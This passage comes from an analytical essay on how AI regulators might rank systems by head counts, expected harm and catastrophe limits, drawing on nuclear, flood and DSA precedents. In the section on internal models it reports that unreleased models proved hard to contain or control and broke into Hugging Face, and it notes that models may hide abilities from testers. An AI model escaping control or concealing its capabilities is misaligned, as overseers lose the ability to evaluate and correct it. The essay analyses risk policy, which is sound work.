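Economists often discount later effects by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, which would shrink these numbers. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit considers this indefensible. If he shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds someone, the distance does not excuse him, and he thinks distance in time does not either. Discounting would also remove nearly all the victims of the waste store from the count, although the poison hurts them just as much.

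Parfit's objection still allows an assessor to give less weight to people who are less likely to exist. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists often ignore the dangers humanity will still face after surviving one. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it will last nine more on average, which amounts to 90 billion people at ten billion per century. That is less than a thousandth of the 100 trillion in the earlier estimate.

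Thorstad also criticizes longtermists for focusing on the total risk over all time rather than the risk in a given period, and for neglecting how populations change. He concludes that correcting these mistakes might lower the value of preventing extinction enough to threaten the longtermist case. But even 90 billion is about 11 times the number of people alive today, and it would be larger if the risk declined in later centuries.

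Another reply is that nobody knows what today's decisions will do to people thousands of years from now. The US National Academy of Sciences took this position on a nuclear waste store planned for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It called the collective risks to future local populations "unknowable", according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001). Bostrom answers that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. For example, a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not provide the number that a tier based on a head count requires.

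Critics can also deny that failing to create people harms anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". On this view, extinction would harm the about 8 billion people alive, not the trillions who might have lived later. Southan (2022) explains that longtermists can avoid the dispute by arguing for better lives in a future population of roughly fixed size. But they would still need to compare outcomes impersonally, because policies that improved those lives would also change who lived them.

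### What each choice does to a tier

Leaving future people out makes lasting harms look small, as with the 20 victims a year of the waste store. Including everyone who might ever live has the opposite effect. Suppose that extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent 100 trillion from existing:

| Yearly chance that a system causes extinction | Average loss per year, counting only the living | Average loss per year, counting future people too |
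|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 100 |

System D, the unreleased model, kills ten people in an average year. If future people count, a system with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of causing extinction would match it. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and almost any software might raise or lower the risk by that much. A translation tool, for example, could help two governments avoid a war or help someone follow instructions for making a weapon.

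Bostrom suggests that saving even a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on extinction risk, which could be good or bad, than for the lives themselves. A regulator who took this literally would rank every system by a guess about its effect on that risk. The severity of a wrongful detention or the number of people a recommender system reaches would hardly affect the ranking, and nearly every system that seemed to raise extinction risk at all would be placed in the top tier.

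A fixed period would avoid both extremes. If a regulator counted everyone harmed over 100 years, including people born during that time, the count would include 2,000 victims of the waste store and only about a century of the births that extinction would prevent. The choice of 100 years would be arbitrary, and the count would leave out 99% of the people the store poisons.

### What rules and classifications do

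None of the head counts in the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law or the three American frontier laws expressly includes people not yet born. The American threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries might cover children born after an incident if its lasting effects injured them. It could not cover people who never existed, because they could not be killed or injured.

The Council of Europe's non-binding HUDERIA guide goes further by suggesting, under scope, that assessors ask whether a system has cumulative effects on people, including "future affected persons", beyond the impacts already identified. An assessor could use this question to record the later victims of the waste store. Since HUDERIA sets no formula, the number of future people would not automatically outweigh the other criteria.

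Bostrom's classification makes duration part of the scale. It sorts risks by scope into five classes:

- personal: one person
- local: a region or a distinct group
- global: all or much of the world's population
- trans-generational: humanity for numerous generations
- pan-generational: all or almost all future generations

He also grades the severity of each risk as imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A fatal car crash is personal and crushing, while a recession in one country is local and endurable. An existential risk is pan-generational and at least crushing. An assessor can use these classes to account for lasting harms without relying on an estimate of how many people will ever live, such as 100 trillion.

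Grey and Segerie (2025) apply this approach to AI in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, but humanity could eventually recover. They call it existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. The existential category therefore depends on permanence rather than on a larger number of people affected. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would belong in it even if the regime killed relatively few people.

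Nuclear regulators have set some limits by estimating the number of future victims and others without a count. The EPA's general standard for nuclear waste, issued in 1985, limited leaks to try to keep fatal cancers to 1,000 over 10,000 years for a repository of a given size. For Yucca Mountain, the EPA limited the dose to one hypothetical person. The eCFR's *Individual-Protection Standard*, the text in force in August 2026, places this person above the most contaminated groundwater outside the site's controlled area. The person drinks two litres of well water a day and otherwise lives like today's residents of nearby Amargosa Valley.

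The EPA's limit for Yucca Mountain is 15 millirem of radiation a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. The agency's summary of the rules, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, gives the end point as 1 million years. The original 2001 rule set no dose limit beyond 10,000 years. A court found in 2004 that this was inconsistent with the National Academy's advice, and the EPA added the later limit in 2008.

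This standard avoids the non-identity problem because it protects whoever lives there, regardless of who would have lived there otherwise. It also needs no population forecast. But a leak gets the same result under this standard whether ten people drink the water or 10,000. The EPA accepted this partly because a leak was unlikely to expose a large population, given the conditions around Yucca Mountain. The National Academy also warned that limiting the risk to individuals would not automatically protect the general public at every possible site.

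An AI rule could copy the EPA's approach by limiting the worst harm a system may do to any one person, whenever that person lives. But the EPA could rely on models of rock and groundwater, and it assumed that people's habits would stay the same because there were too many possible future societies to predict. The long-term effects of AI, however, depend largely on how society changes. Such a limit would also not account for extinction, because nobody would be left to suffer harm above it.

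## Catastrophes with a low probability

System D, the unreleased model, has a 0.001% chance each year of contributing to a million deaths, mostly of people who have never heard of it. Otherwise it harms nobody. An inspector who knows only that it has 500 users knows almost nothing about how likely that disaster is or how many people it would kill.

### Expected harm and the number of users

Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. For system D, this is 0.00001 × 1,000,000, or 10 deaths a year.

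Counting users works much better when each use brings a separate small risk, as with the chatbot that causes a serious injury in one conversation in a million. For system D, the number of users reflects only one route to disaster, which is misuse by a user. Suppose that each user has a 1 in 10 billion chance each year of deliberately misusing the model to kill a million people. The 500 staff account for a yearly chance of 1 in 20 million, which is 0.5% of the model's total risk. The other 99.5% comes from other routes, such as outsiders stealing the model or the model escaping the company's control. Releasing the model to 50 million people would raise the chance of misuse to 1 in 200 a year, so a regulator would want to know about a release. But the regulator could not conclude from the low number of users that the model is safe before release.

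### Why the average can be too low

Assessors often estimate an average from past accidents. This works badly when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare but very large losses make up much of the total. Here is an invented industry with three kinds of accident:

| Deaths per accident | How often it happens | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 10 years | 1 |
| 1,000 | Once in 100 years | 10 |
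| 100,000 | Once in 1,000 years | 100 |

The true average is 111 deaths a year. But there is a 58% chance that 50 years of records would contain neither of the larger kinds of accident, and the average calculated from those records would be about one death a year.

System D's risk is even harder to estimate, because its only possible accident is the large one. After ten years without a disaster, engineers could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of one is below about 26%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would have to watch the system run safely for about 300,000 years.

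A disaster that kills a million people once in 100,000 years has the same average annual death toll as accidents that kill ten people every year. After a small accident, hospitals can treat the survivors and investigators can find the cause before another one happens. A disaster that killed a million people might overwhelm the hospitals and cause further deaths that the estimate left out.

Some losses also prevent the later gains that would offset them in an average. A company that made a yearly bet with a 99% chance of doubling its money and a 1% chance of bankruptcy would do extremely well on average, but would have a 63% chance of going bankrupt within a century. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to enjoy the safe years that offset the disaster in the calculation.

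One remedy is to add a penalty for how widely the outcomes vary. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, compares a system with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person with a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both average 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 0.1 deaths for the first system and 1 for the second.

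A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed adding three standard deviations to the average number of deaths per year and comparing the total with a national limit. The limit is 1 for risks that people neither choose nor benefit from, such as a nearby factory, and 10,000 for mountain climbing. A system that killed exactly ten people every year would score 10 under this formula, while System D, which has the same average, would score about 9,500.

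The probability may also be wrong. Suppose an assessor puts system D's yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, but admits a 10% chance that the analysis missed something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 9,000, and the expected harm is 109 deaths a year instead of 10. More than 90% of that total comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people

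Regulators of chemical plants have worked on this problem for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The curve never rises as N grows, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, and a plant exceeds it if its curve rises above the line at any point. The usual formula is:

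F = C / N^a

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and *a* determines how quickly the limit falls as the death toll rises. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which TU Delft calls a risk-neutral limit. If *a* is 2, it must be 100 times rarer, which makes the limit risk-averse.

HSE proposes a single point rather than a line. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch limit for hazardous installations is a line, with C = 0.001 and *a* = 2. Dutch authorities may approve a plant that exceeds this limit, but they must justify doing so.

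Drawing a line through the British point requires an assumption about the slope. If *a* is 1, C is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01. The two lines then give these limits:

| People killed | British limit, assuming *a* = 1 | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |
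| 1 million or more | Once in 100 million years | Once in a quadrillion (10^15) years |

System D has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people. That probability is 1,000 times the extended British limit and 10 billion times the extended Dutch limit. For an accident with that probability, the British limit would be 1,000 deaths and the Dutch limit would be ten.

Limits on the risk to each individual would miss system D. HSE treats a 1 in a million chance of death per year as very low. If system D's victims could be anyone among 8 billion people, each person's chance of dying because of it is about 1 in 800 million per year.

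### Whether the limits can stretch that far

Readers have good reason to distrust the bottom row of the table. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criterion's figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on Canvey Island, and ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. Nobody has made a similar judgement about accidents that kill 20,000 times as many people as the accident in the British criterion.

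The answer also depends heavily on the slope, *a*. If *a* were 2 instead of 1, the British limit for a million deaths would be once in 2 trillion years, and system D would exceed it by a factor of 20 million instead of 1,000.

The limit for each site also depends on how many sites share the national limit. TU Delft shows that the Dutch limit for an installation matches the flood committee's formula if the country has 1,000 independent installations. There are far fewer developers of frontier models. With ten sites instead of 1,000, the same formula would make the limit 100 times looser, but system D would still exceed it by a factor of 100 million.

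At this end of the graph, nobody could check whether a system complied, because a quadrillion years is about 70,000 times the age of the universe.

Critics also object to F-N limits within their normal range. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that the limits can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Part of the problem is that only the point closest to the limit, or furthest above it, affects the verdict. Suppose one plant can have only accidents that kill ten people, and these happen once in 1,000 years, exactly at the British limit. Another plant reaches the limit at ten deaths and at every tenfold step up to a million. Both plants are just tolerable by this test, although the second kills 5.5 times as many people on average.

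*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of inconsistency. One system kills ten people once every ten years, and another kills 100 people once every 100 years. Under a limit of F = 1/N, each is exactly at the limit. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit to allow for two systems, the combination reaches only 55% of the new limit, when it should be exactly at it. The owner could make both kinds of accident about 80% more frequent and still comply. An AI company could exploit the same flaw by choosing whether to have its models assessed separately or as a group.

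Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, which means the average harm. Their approach can still give extra weight to large accidents, but the regulator must state how much worse each additional death makes an accident. Governments do not apply this extra weight consistently. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on safety policy, the limits for industrial sites in the Netherlands give extra weight to large death tolls, while cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences count each death equally.

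If large accidents were given no extra weight, system D would rank the same as a product that kills ten people every year. This is much less severe than exceeding a limit by a factor of 10 billion, but few regulators would leave such a product in the lowest tier.

### Attempts to measure catastrophic risk from AI

According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can design to this limit, which equals one failure in about 114,000 years of non-stop flying. System D's yearly chance of disaster is slightly higher, and its disaster would affect a million people, while an airliner carries a few hundred.

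AI developers seldom state limits in this form. They mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these thresholds with the limits used in other dangerous industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scored 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The reviewers found no explicit tolerance in its framework and wanted a maximum risk for each kind of danger, ideally stated as a probability and a severity.

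A risk limit can be vague even when it includes a probability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Because this limit sets no minimum damage, one broken substation would count the same as a national blackout.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to adapt the older methods. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, breaks an accident down into steps and estimates the probability of each. For AI, the steps might be that a model has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse succeeds. If the chances are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100, the overall chance is 1 in 100,000, the same as for system D. Errors multiply too,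 so if all three estimates are too low by a factor of three, the true chance is 27 times higher, and system D would kill an average of 270 people a year.

Because exact probabilities would suggest more precision than the evidence supports, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands. Each likelihood band covers a tenfold range, and there are six levels of severity. A table then converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are two of its rows, turned on their side:

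| Severity | Deaths | Risk level if the chance is at least 1 in 10 | Risk level if the chance is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | 4 | 1 |
| Tragic | 20 or more | 5 | 2 |
| Severe | 700 or more | 7 | 3 |
| Devastating | 40,000 or more | 8 | 4 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million or more | 9 | 6 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | 9 | 7 |

System D is at level 4, the same level as a system that kills exactly ten people every year, so the table matches expected harm here and adds no penalty for a single huge accident. It adds one only at higher death tolls. If system D's disaster killed 3.5 million people instead of a million, its level would rise from 4 to 6.

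The table also gives level 0 to anything with a chance below one in a trillion, even if it would kill 500 million people. The examples for that band include a perpetual motion machine. The extended Dutch limit for a million deaths is in the same band, so to meet it a developer would have to show that a disaster was about as unlikely as something physics rules out.

Wisakanto and colleagues derived the death tolls by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, so the levels become wider as the harms grow. They wanted the levels to reflect how harm can cascade through society, and chose a starting point that would make them practical. An assessor should therefore give little weight to whether a disaster falls just above or just below a boundary. A disaster with slightly more than a million deaths is in the fourth of six levels on this scale, but would be in the top level of five on the scale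 that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts.

The result is an estimate of risk, and someone else still has to decide how much risk is too much. For that decision, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining likelihood with graded scales of harm, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, and leaving a margin of safety. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds because reliable data might not be available until after a catastrophe.

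Most of the thresholds that Raman and colleagues propose concern capabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as the internet and scientific papers. They base the threshold on knowledge because nobody can reliably estimate the risk posed by someone who has it. A novice who learns how to make a weapon, for example, might pose little risk if the materials are impossible to get. They also warn that relying only on probabilistic risk assessment could draw attention away from dangers whose probability can't be meaningfully estimated.

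Some developers judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Raman and colleagues caution that comparing each new model with other recent models could let the total risk keep growing. If each of ten successive releases increased the risk by 10%, each increase would look small, but the total risk would end up 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to convert several companies' thresholds into a common measure of expected harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without. The difference is the harm AI adds. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500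 and the success rate to 4%, the total rises to $300 million, so AI adds $200 million.

This worked tolerably well for cyberattacks, although many of the inputs were the team's own illustrative assumptions. Even the starting point was uncertain, since the estimate they used for worldwide cybercrime losses ranged from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. That is a serious gap, because a biological attack is one of the few ways a model might plausibly contribute to a million deaths.

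*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. The landmark 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents could break a meltdown into failures of known parts, but a general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of parts and can fail in ways nobody has thought to include.

Jackson and colleagues discuss the option of using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Assessors can use it to update an early guess about a model like system D as test results and incident reports arrive. But experts still have to supply many of the initial probabilities, and they may be badly wrong about events that have never happened.

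### Models kept inside a company

System D is invented, but companies do withhold their most powerful models from the public. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

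A criterion based on reach would put such a model in the lowest tier, because it has no customers. Other rules may cover it, such as the EU's computation threshold or the American state laws that require large developers to assess internal use. But a regulator that relied on reach alone would give the least oversight to the models that most worry their developers. If companies release only the models they can control, more dangerous models may even have fewer users.

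The number of staff is also a poor measure of how much work an internal model does. If 500 employees each ran 200 copies, 100,000 copies would be running. Some of them might write code for a product with 40 million customers. A hidden flaw in that code could affect all of those customers, even if none had ever used the model.

Keeping a model in-house makes some misuse harder. A terrorist cannot ask it for advice without stealing it or recruiting an insider. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. It is lower when access is restricted and may be higher when anyone can download the model. If releasing a model to the public would add $200 million a year in expected harm, a multiplier of 0.1 would reduce that to $20 million.

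The multiplier accounts for people misusing a model, but not for a model acting against its developer's wishes. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so models have already harmed an outside company without being released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Internal models can also speed up the development of more powerful ones. Anterola and colleagues treat this danger separately because automated AI research could worsen many risks rather than lead to one particular kind of harm. They propose checking whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its previous trend. A model with a few hundred users could cross that threshold.

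### Counting potential victims instead of users

Defenders of head counts can accept all this and reply that regulators should count potential victims instead of users. System D would then score at least a million, however few people used it. The casualty thresholds in American state laws are already based on victims.

This corrects the ranking, but "potential" victims can't include those of every conceivable disaster. A terrorist could use a spreadsheet to plan a biological attack, or a search engine to find a laboratory supplier. If such cases counted, both tools would have a million potential victims too, and the count would no longer distinguish them from system D.

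A regulator could exclude disasters below some minimum probability. System D's million victims would count if the minimum were 1 in a million a year, but not if it were 1 in 10,000. Either way, the regulator needs to know the disaster's probability, which assessors find hard to estimate. Suppose one assessor puts system D's chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 10 million. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year on the higher estimate and 0.1 on the lower one. If the cut-off for the top tier were one expected death a year, system D would be in that tier only on the higher estimate.

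The assessors can sometimes agree on the tier without agreeing on the probability. Both of their estimates are above the extended British limit of 1 in 100 million, so both would conclude that the risk is intolerable. But a developer could then keep a model out of the top tier only by showing that the chance was below that limit, which no existing method can do for a general-purpose model. In practice, every model that might plausibly contribute to a million deaths would be in the top tier.

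That may be acceptable if only a few models qualify. A regulator that judged severity first could use the number of potential victims to choose which models to examine, then test what each one can do. For example, testers could check whether a model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. This approach doesn't require a count of users or a precise probability. However, Raman and colleagues caution that advanced models may be able to hide their abilities from testers.

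## Whether the number can be measured and who can shift it

Even a rule that uses a head count only as a first filter needs a count that different people would reach independently. Supporters see this consistency as the main advantage of counting, but someone first has to decide whom to count, and that choice can change the result by a factor of thousands.

Take an invented program that ranks CVs for 300 employers. Every figure in this table could be accurate:

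| Count | Number | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Employers with a licence | 300 | Developer |
| Recruiters' accounts | 900 | Developer |
| Recruiters, some of whom share accounts | 2,000 | Employers |
| Applicants in an average month | 80,000 | Each employer has part of it |
| Applicants in a year | 600,000 | Each employer has part of it |
| Applicants and their households in a year | 1.4 million | Nobody |
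| Applications in a year | 1.5 million | Developer |

A threshold of 100,000 people would cover this program if the regulator counted a year's applicants, but not if it counted a month's. It also matters who counts. The developer's logs show 1.5 million applications, but the average employer handles only 5,000, so a rule that made each employer count separately might not cover any employer.

The yearly number of applicants is hard to establish because many people apply to several employers. To remove the duplicates, the developer would have to match names or email addresses across all 300 employers, which would mean processing more personal data just to produce the count.

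### Models, downloads and agents

The CV program at least has one purpose and a contract with each employer. When other companies build a general-purpose model into their products, the model's developer can count the requests they send, but usually can't tell how many people are behind them.

Those companies could report their own users, but anyone who used several of the products would be counted several times in the total. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) adds up the EU users of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for a combined reach of 262.9 million. The number of different people could be as low as 159.1 million, ChatGPT's own figure, if all Reddit and Roblox users also used ChatGPT.

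A developer that publishes a model's weights may not see the requests people send to the model. It can count downloads, but one download might run a service for a million people, and an automated test might download the same file every night without serving anyone. Other developers can also modify the model and share it under a new name.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, affect people who never chose to use them. If someone asks an agent to find a flat and it writes to 400 landlords, the developer has one user and a log of 400 email addresses, several of which may belong to the same letting agency. Agents can also inflate other companies' user counts, because a website may record an agent's visit as a person's. The preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets providers leave bots out of these counts if they can do so without extra tracking, but doesn't require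 them to.

### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The DSA is the best test of these problems so far, because companies have disputed its user count in court. An online platform or search engine enters the Act's top tier if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. It must then assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to its data.

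Providers publish their own user numbers every six months. The European Commission uses these figures to decide who meets the threshold, Euronews (2025) reported, although the Act also allows it to request more data or rely on any other information it has. The European Commission's list of services in the top tier shows how much each figure can leave out:

| Service | Monthly users in the EU | What this figure leaves out |
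|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 45.2 million logged-in users | 132.5 million visits by people who had not logged in |
| Zalando | 26.8 million for other sellers' content | 74.5 million for Zalando's own shop, with some overlap likely |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million for Channels, its broadcasting feature | People who only send private messages |
| ChatGPT | 159.1 million for search | People who only use the chatbot without web search |

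If only logged-in users counted, LinkedIn would fall below the threshold after losing less than half a percent of them. Adding the 132.5 million visits would not give a count of people, because one person may visit many times.

### Zalando's missing records

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell on its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. A shopper who sees information from one of those other sellers counts as a user of the platform, even without buying anything.

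The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users when it placed Zalando in the top tier in 2023. Zalando claimed about 30 million, which it estimated from the value of the other sellers' sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission. The CJEU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that some items had a single product page whoever the seller was, and shoppers found out the seller only after choosing details such as a size. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' information, so the Commission could assume that all of them had.

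Zalando's estimate was weak because the value of sales is a poor guide to who looked at what. But the Commission's 83 million was an upper limit rather than a measurement. In effect, the court made the company bear the consequences of its missing records. Zalando appealed in November 2025, arguing among other things that the court had wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

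### Two counts for TikTok

A week after the Zalando ruling, the same court decided a dispute over a different way of counting. The Commission charges companies in the top tier a yearly supervision fee that depends partly on how many users they have. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

For the 2023 fees, the Commission estimated each company's users with data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It did not rely on the companies' own figures because it found their methods hard to compare and some companies had claimed confidentiality. TikTok objected that the estimate of its users differed from the number used to decide its tier.

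The EU General Court held in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) that the Commission may use one method for all companies, but must define "active users" the same way for fees as for tiers. The Commission had also wrongly attached its method to each fee decision, when the DSA required a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament and national governments can object.

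The court therefore annulled the fee decisions for TikTok and Meta, but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. The Commission appealed in both cases (Brandstätter, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*, 2025). The rulings left open whether it is fair to rely on outside data (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025). Five companies, including Google and Amazon, have since brought new challenges to the fees, partly over how the Commission measures users (MLex, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*, 2026).

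Outside estimates are better suited to dividing a fee among companies than to enforcing a threshold. If every estimate is 20% too high, each company's share of the users stays the same. But the same error would turn 40 million real users into 48 million and put a service in the wrong tier.

### ChatGPT's search users

OpenAI publishes an EU user figure only for ChatGPT's search features. According to Search Engine Land, that figure rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, leaving it 3.7 million short of the threshold. By October 2025 it had reached 120 million (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

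On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, based on a figure of 159.1 million users. It was the first AI chatbot in the top tier, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives an average of 185.6 million users for the six months to September 2026.

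Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call the 159.1 million "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, because the chatbot can answer without searching the web. The figure includes someone who uses it to look up a train time online, but not someone who talks to it every night about depression without triggering a search.

This narrow count follows from the law, which has a category for search engines but none for chatbots. It may have delayed ChatGPT's entry into the top tier. If at least 3.7 million people in the EU used the chatbot without its search features in the six months to March 2025, a count of the whole product would have passed the threshold one reporting period earlier. The narrow count may also limit what OpenAI has to do now. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose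 risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided.

A chatbot can also come under the rules without any count of its own users if it is built into a service they already cover. Grok is built into the social network X, which was already in the top tier. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok as part of its supervision of X.

### Changing tier without changing the risk

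A company could try to get into a lower tier by splitting its product. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million users in the EU, and its developer divides it into a work app and a home app with 30 million users each. Everyone still talks to the same model, but neither app reaches the 45 million threshold. The DSA counts each service separately, as the five Google services on the Commission's list show, so the Commission would have to argue that the two apps were one service. Counting all of a model's users together, as Röttger and colleagues propose, would prevent this.

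Firms can also stay just below a threshold. In France, many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, and economists have found far more firms reporting 49 employees than 50. Some of these firms may have stopped hiring, while others may be under-reporting their staff. British traders also cluster just below the turnover at which they must register for value added tax.

The DSA's published figures can't show whether online services do the same, because a service below the threshold may not give an exact number. For example, the photo site Pexels reports only that it had fewer than 45 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, which could mean 4 million or 44 million. A company that does limit its growth exposes fewer people, but the reduction can be trivial, since 44.9 million users is less than half a percent below 45.1 million.

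A company can also change the estimate of risk rather than the number of users. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk suits the company. For example, a company can choose which event's probability to report. The earlier chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious injury in each conversation, but is almost certain to seriously injure someone over 10 million conversations a year. If 50,000 users had 200 of those conversations each, its developer could also truthfully report a 1 in 5,000 chance per user per year. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, only the yearly figure for the whole service would put the chatbot in the top tier. A law can prevent this by defining the event, for example as at least one serious injury anywhere in the service during a year.

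A company can also avoid collecting data. If it estimates probability purely from the harms it has observed, a harm it has never observed gets a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this rewards companies for looking less. Suppose the developer reviews a random sample of the chatbot's 10 million conversations a year and can recognise every injury in the sample:

| Conversations reviewed | Chance of finding no injuries | Estimated injuries per year if it finds none | Upper limit per year if it finds none (95% confidence) |
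|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0 | About 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0 | About 300 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0 | About 30 |

The true average is ten injuries a year, but the developer that reviews the fewest conversations is the most likely to report none. Requiring it to report the upper limit would instead give it a reason to review more conversations, because that would be the only way to lower its estimate.

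Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to do this, but they do not document any company doing it. Companies do have the opportunity, because the AI Act leaves providers to judge whether their own systems qualify for its exemption for minor tasks.

### Whether other measures are harder to shift

Every other measure can also move without any change in the danger:

| Measure | How a developer could lower it | What an inspector could check |
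|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Split the product or use a narrower definition | Accounts, logs and outside estimates |
| Gravity of harm | Describe the harm in milder terms | Complaints, court records and interviews with affected people |
| Training computation | Stop just below the threshold, or train a small model on a larger one's answers | Training records, chip purchases and electricity bills |
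| Probability of catastrophe | Choose favourable assumptions | Very little, if the event has never happened |

User counts do fairly well in this comparison. The two figures in Zalando's case differed by less than a factor of three, although they came from opposing sides in a lawsuit. By contrast, the highest and lowest figures for cybercrime losses that Anterola and colleagues started from differed by a factor of ten. Training computation is probably easier to audit than the number of users because it produces bills, but only if developers keep honest records of which training runs went into a model.

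Gravity is the hardest of these to verify from a company's own records, but splitting a product doesn't reduce it. A year of wrongful detention is just as bad if the developer sells the parole tool as two separate programs. A regulator that checks both gravity and the number of users is therefore harder to evade, because a trick that lowers one may not lower the other.

### Making the number harder to shift

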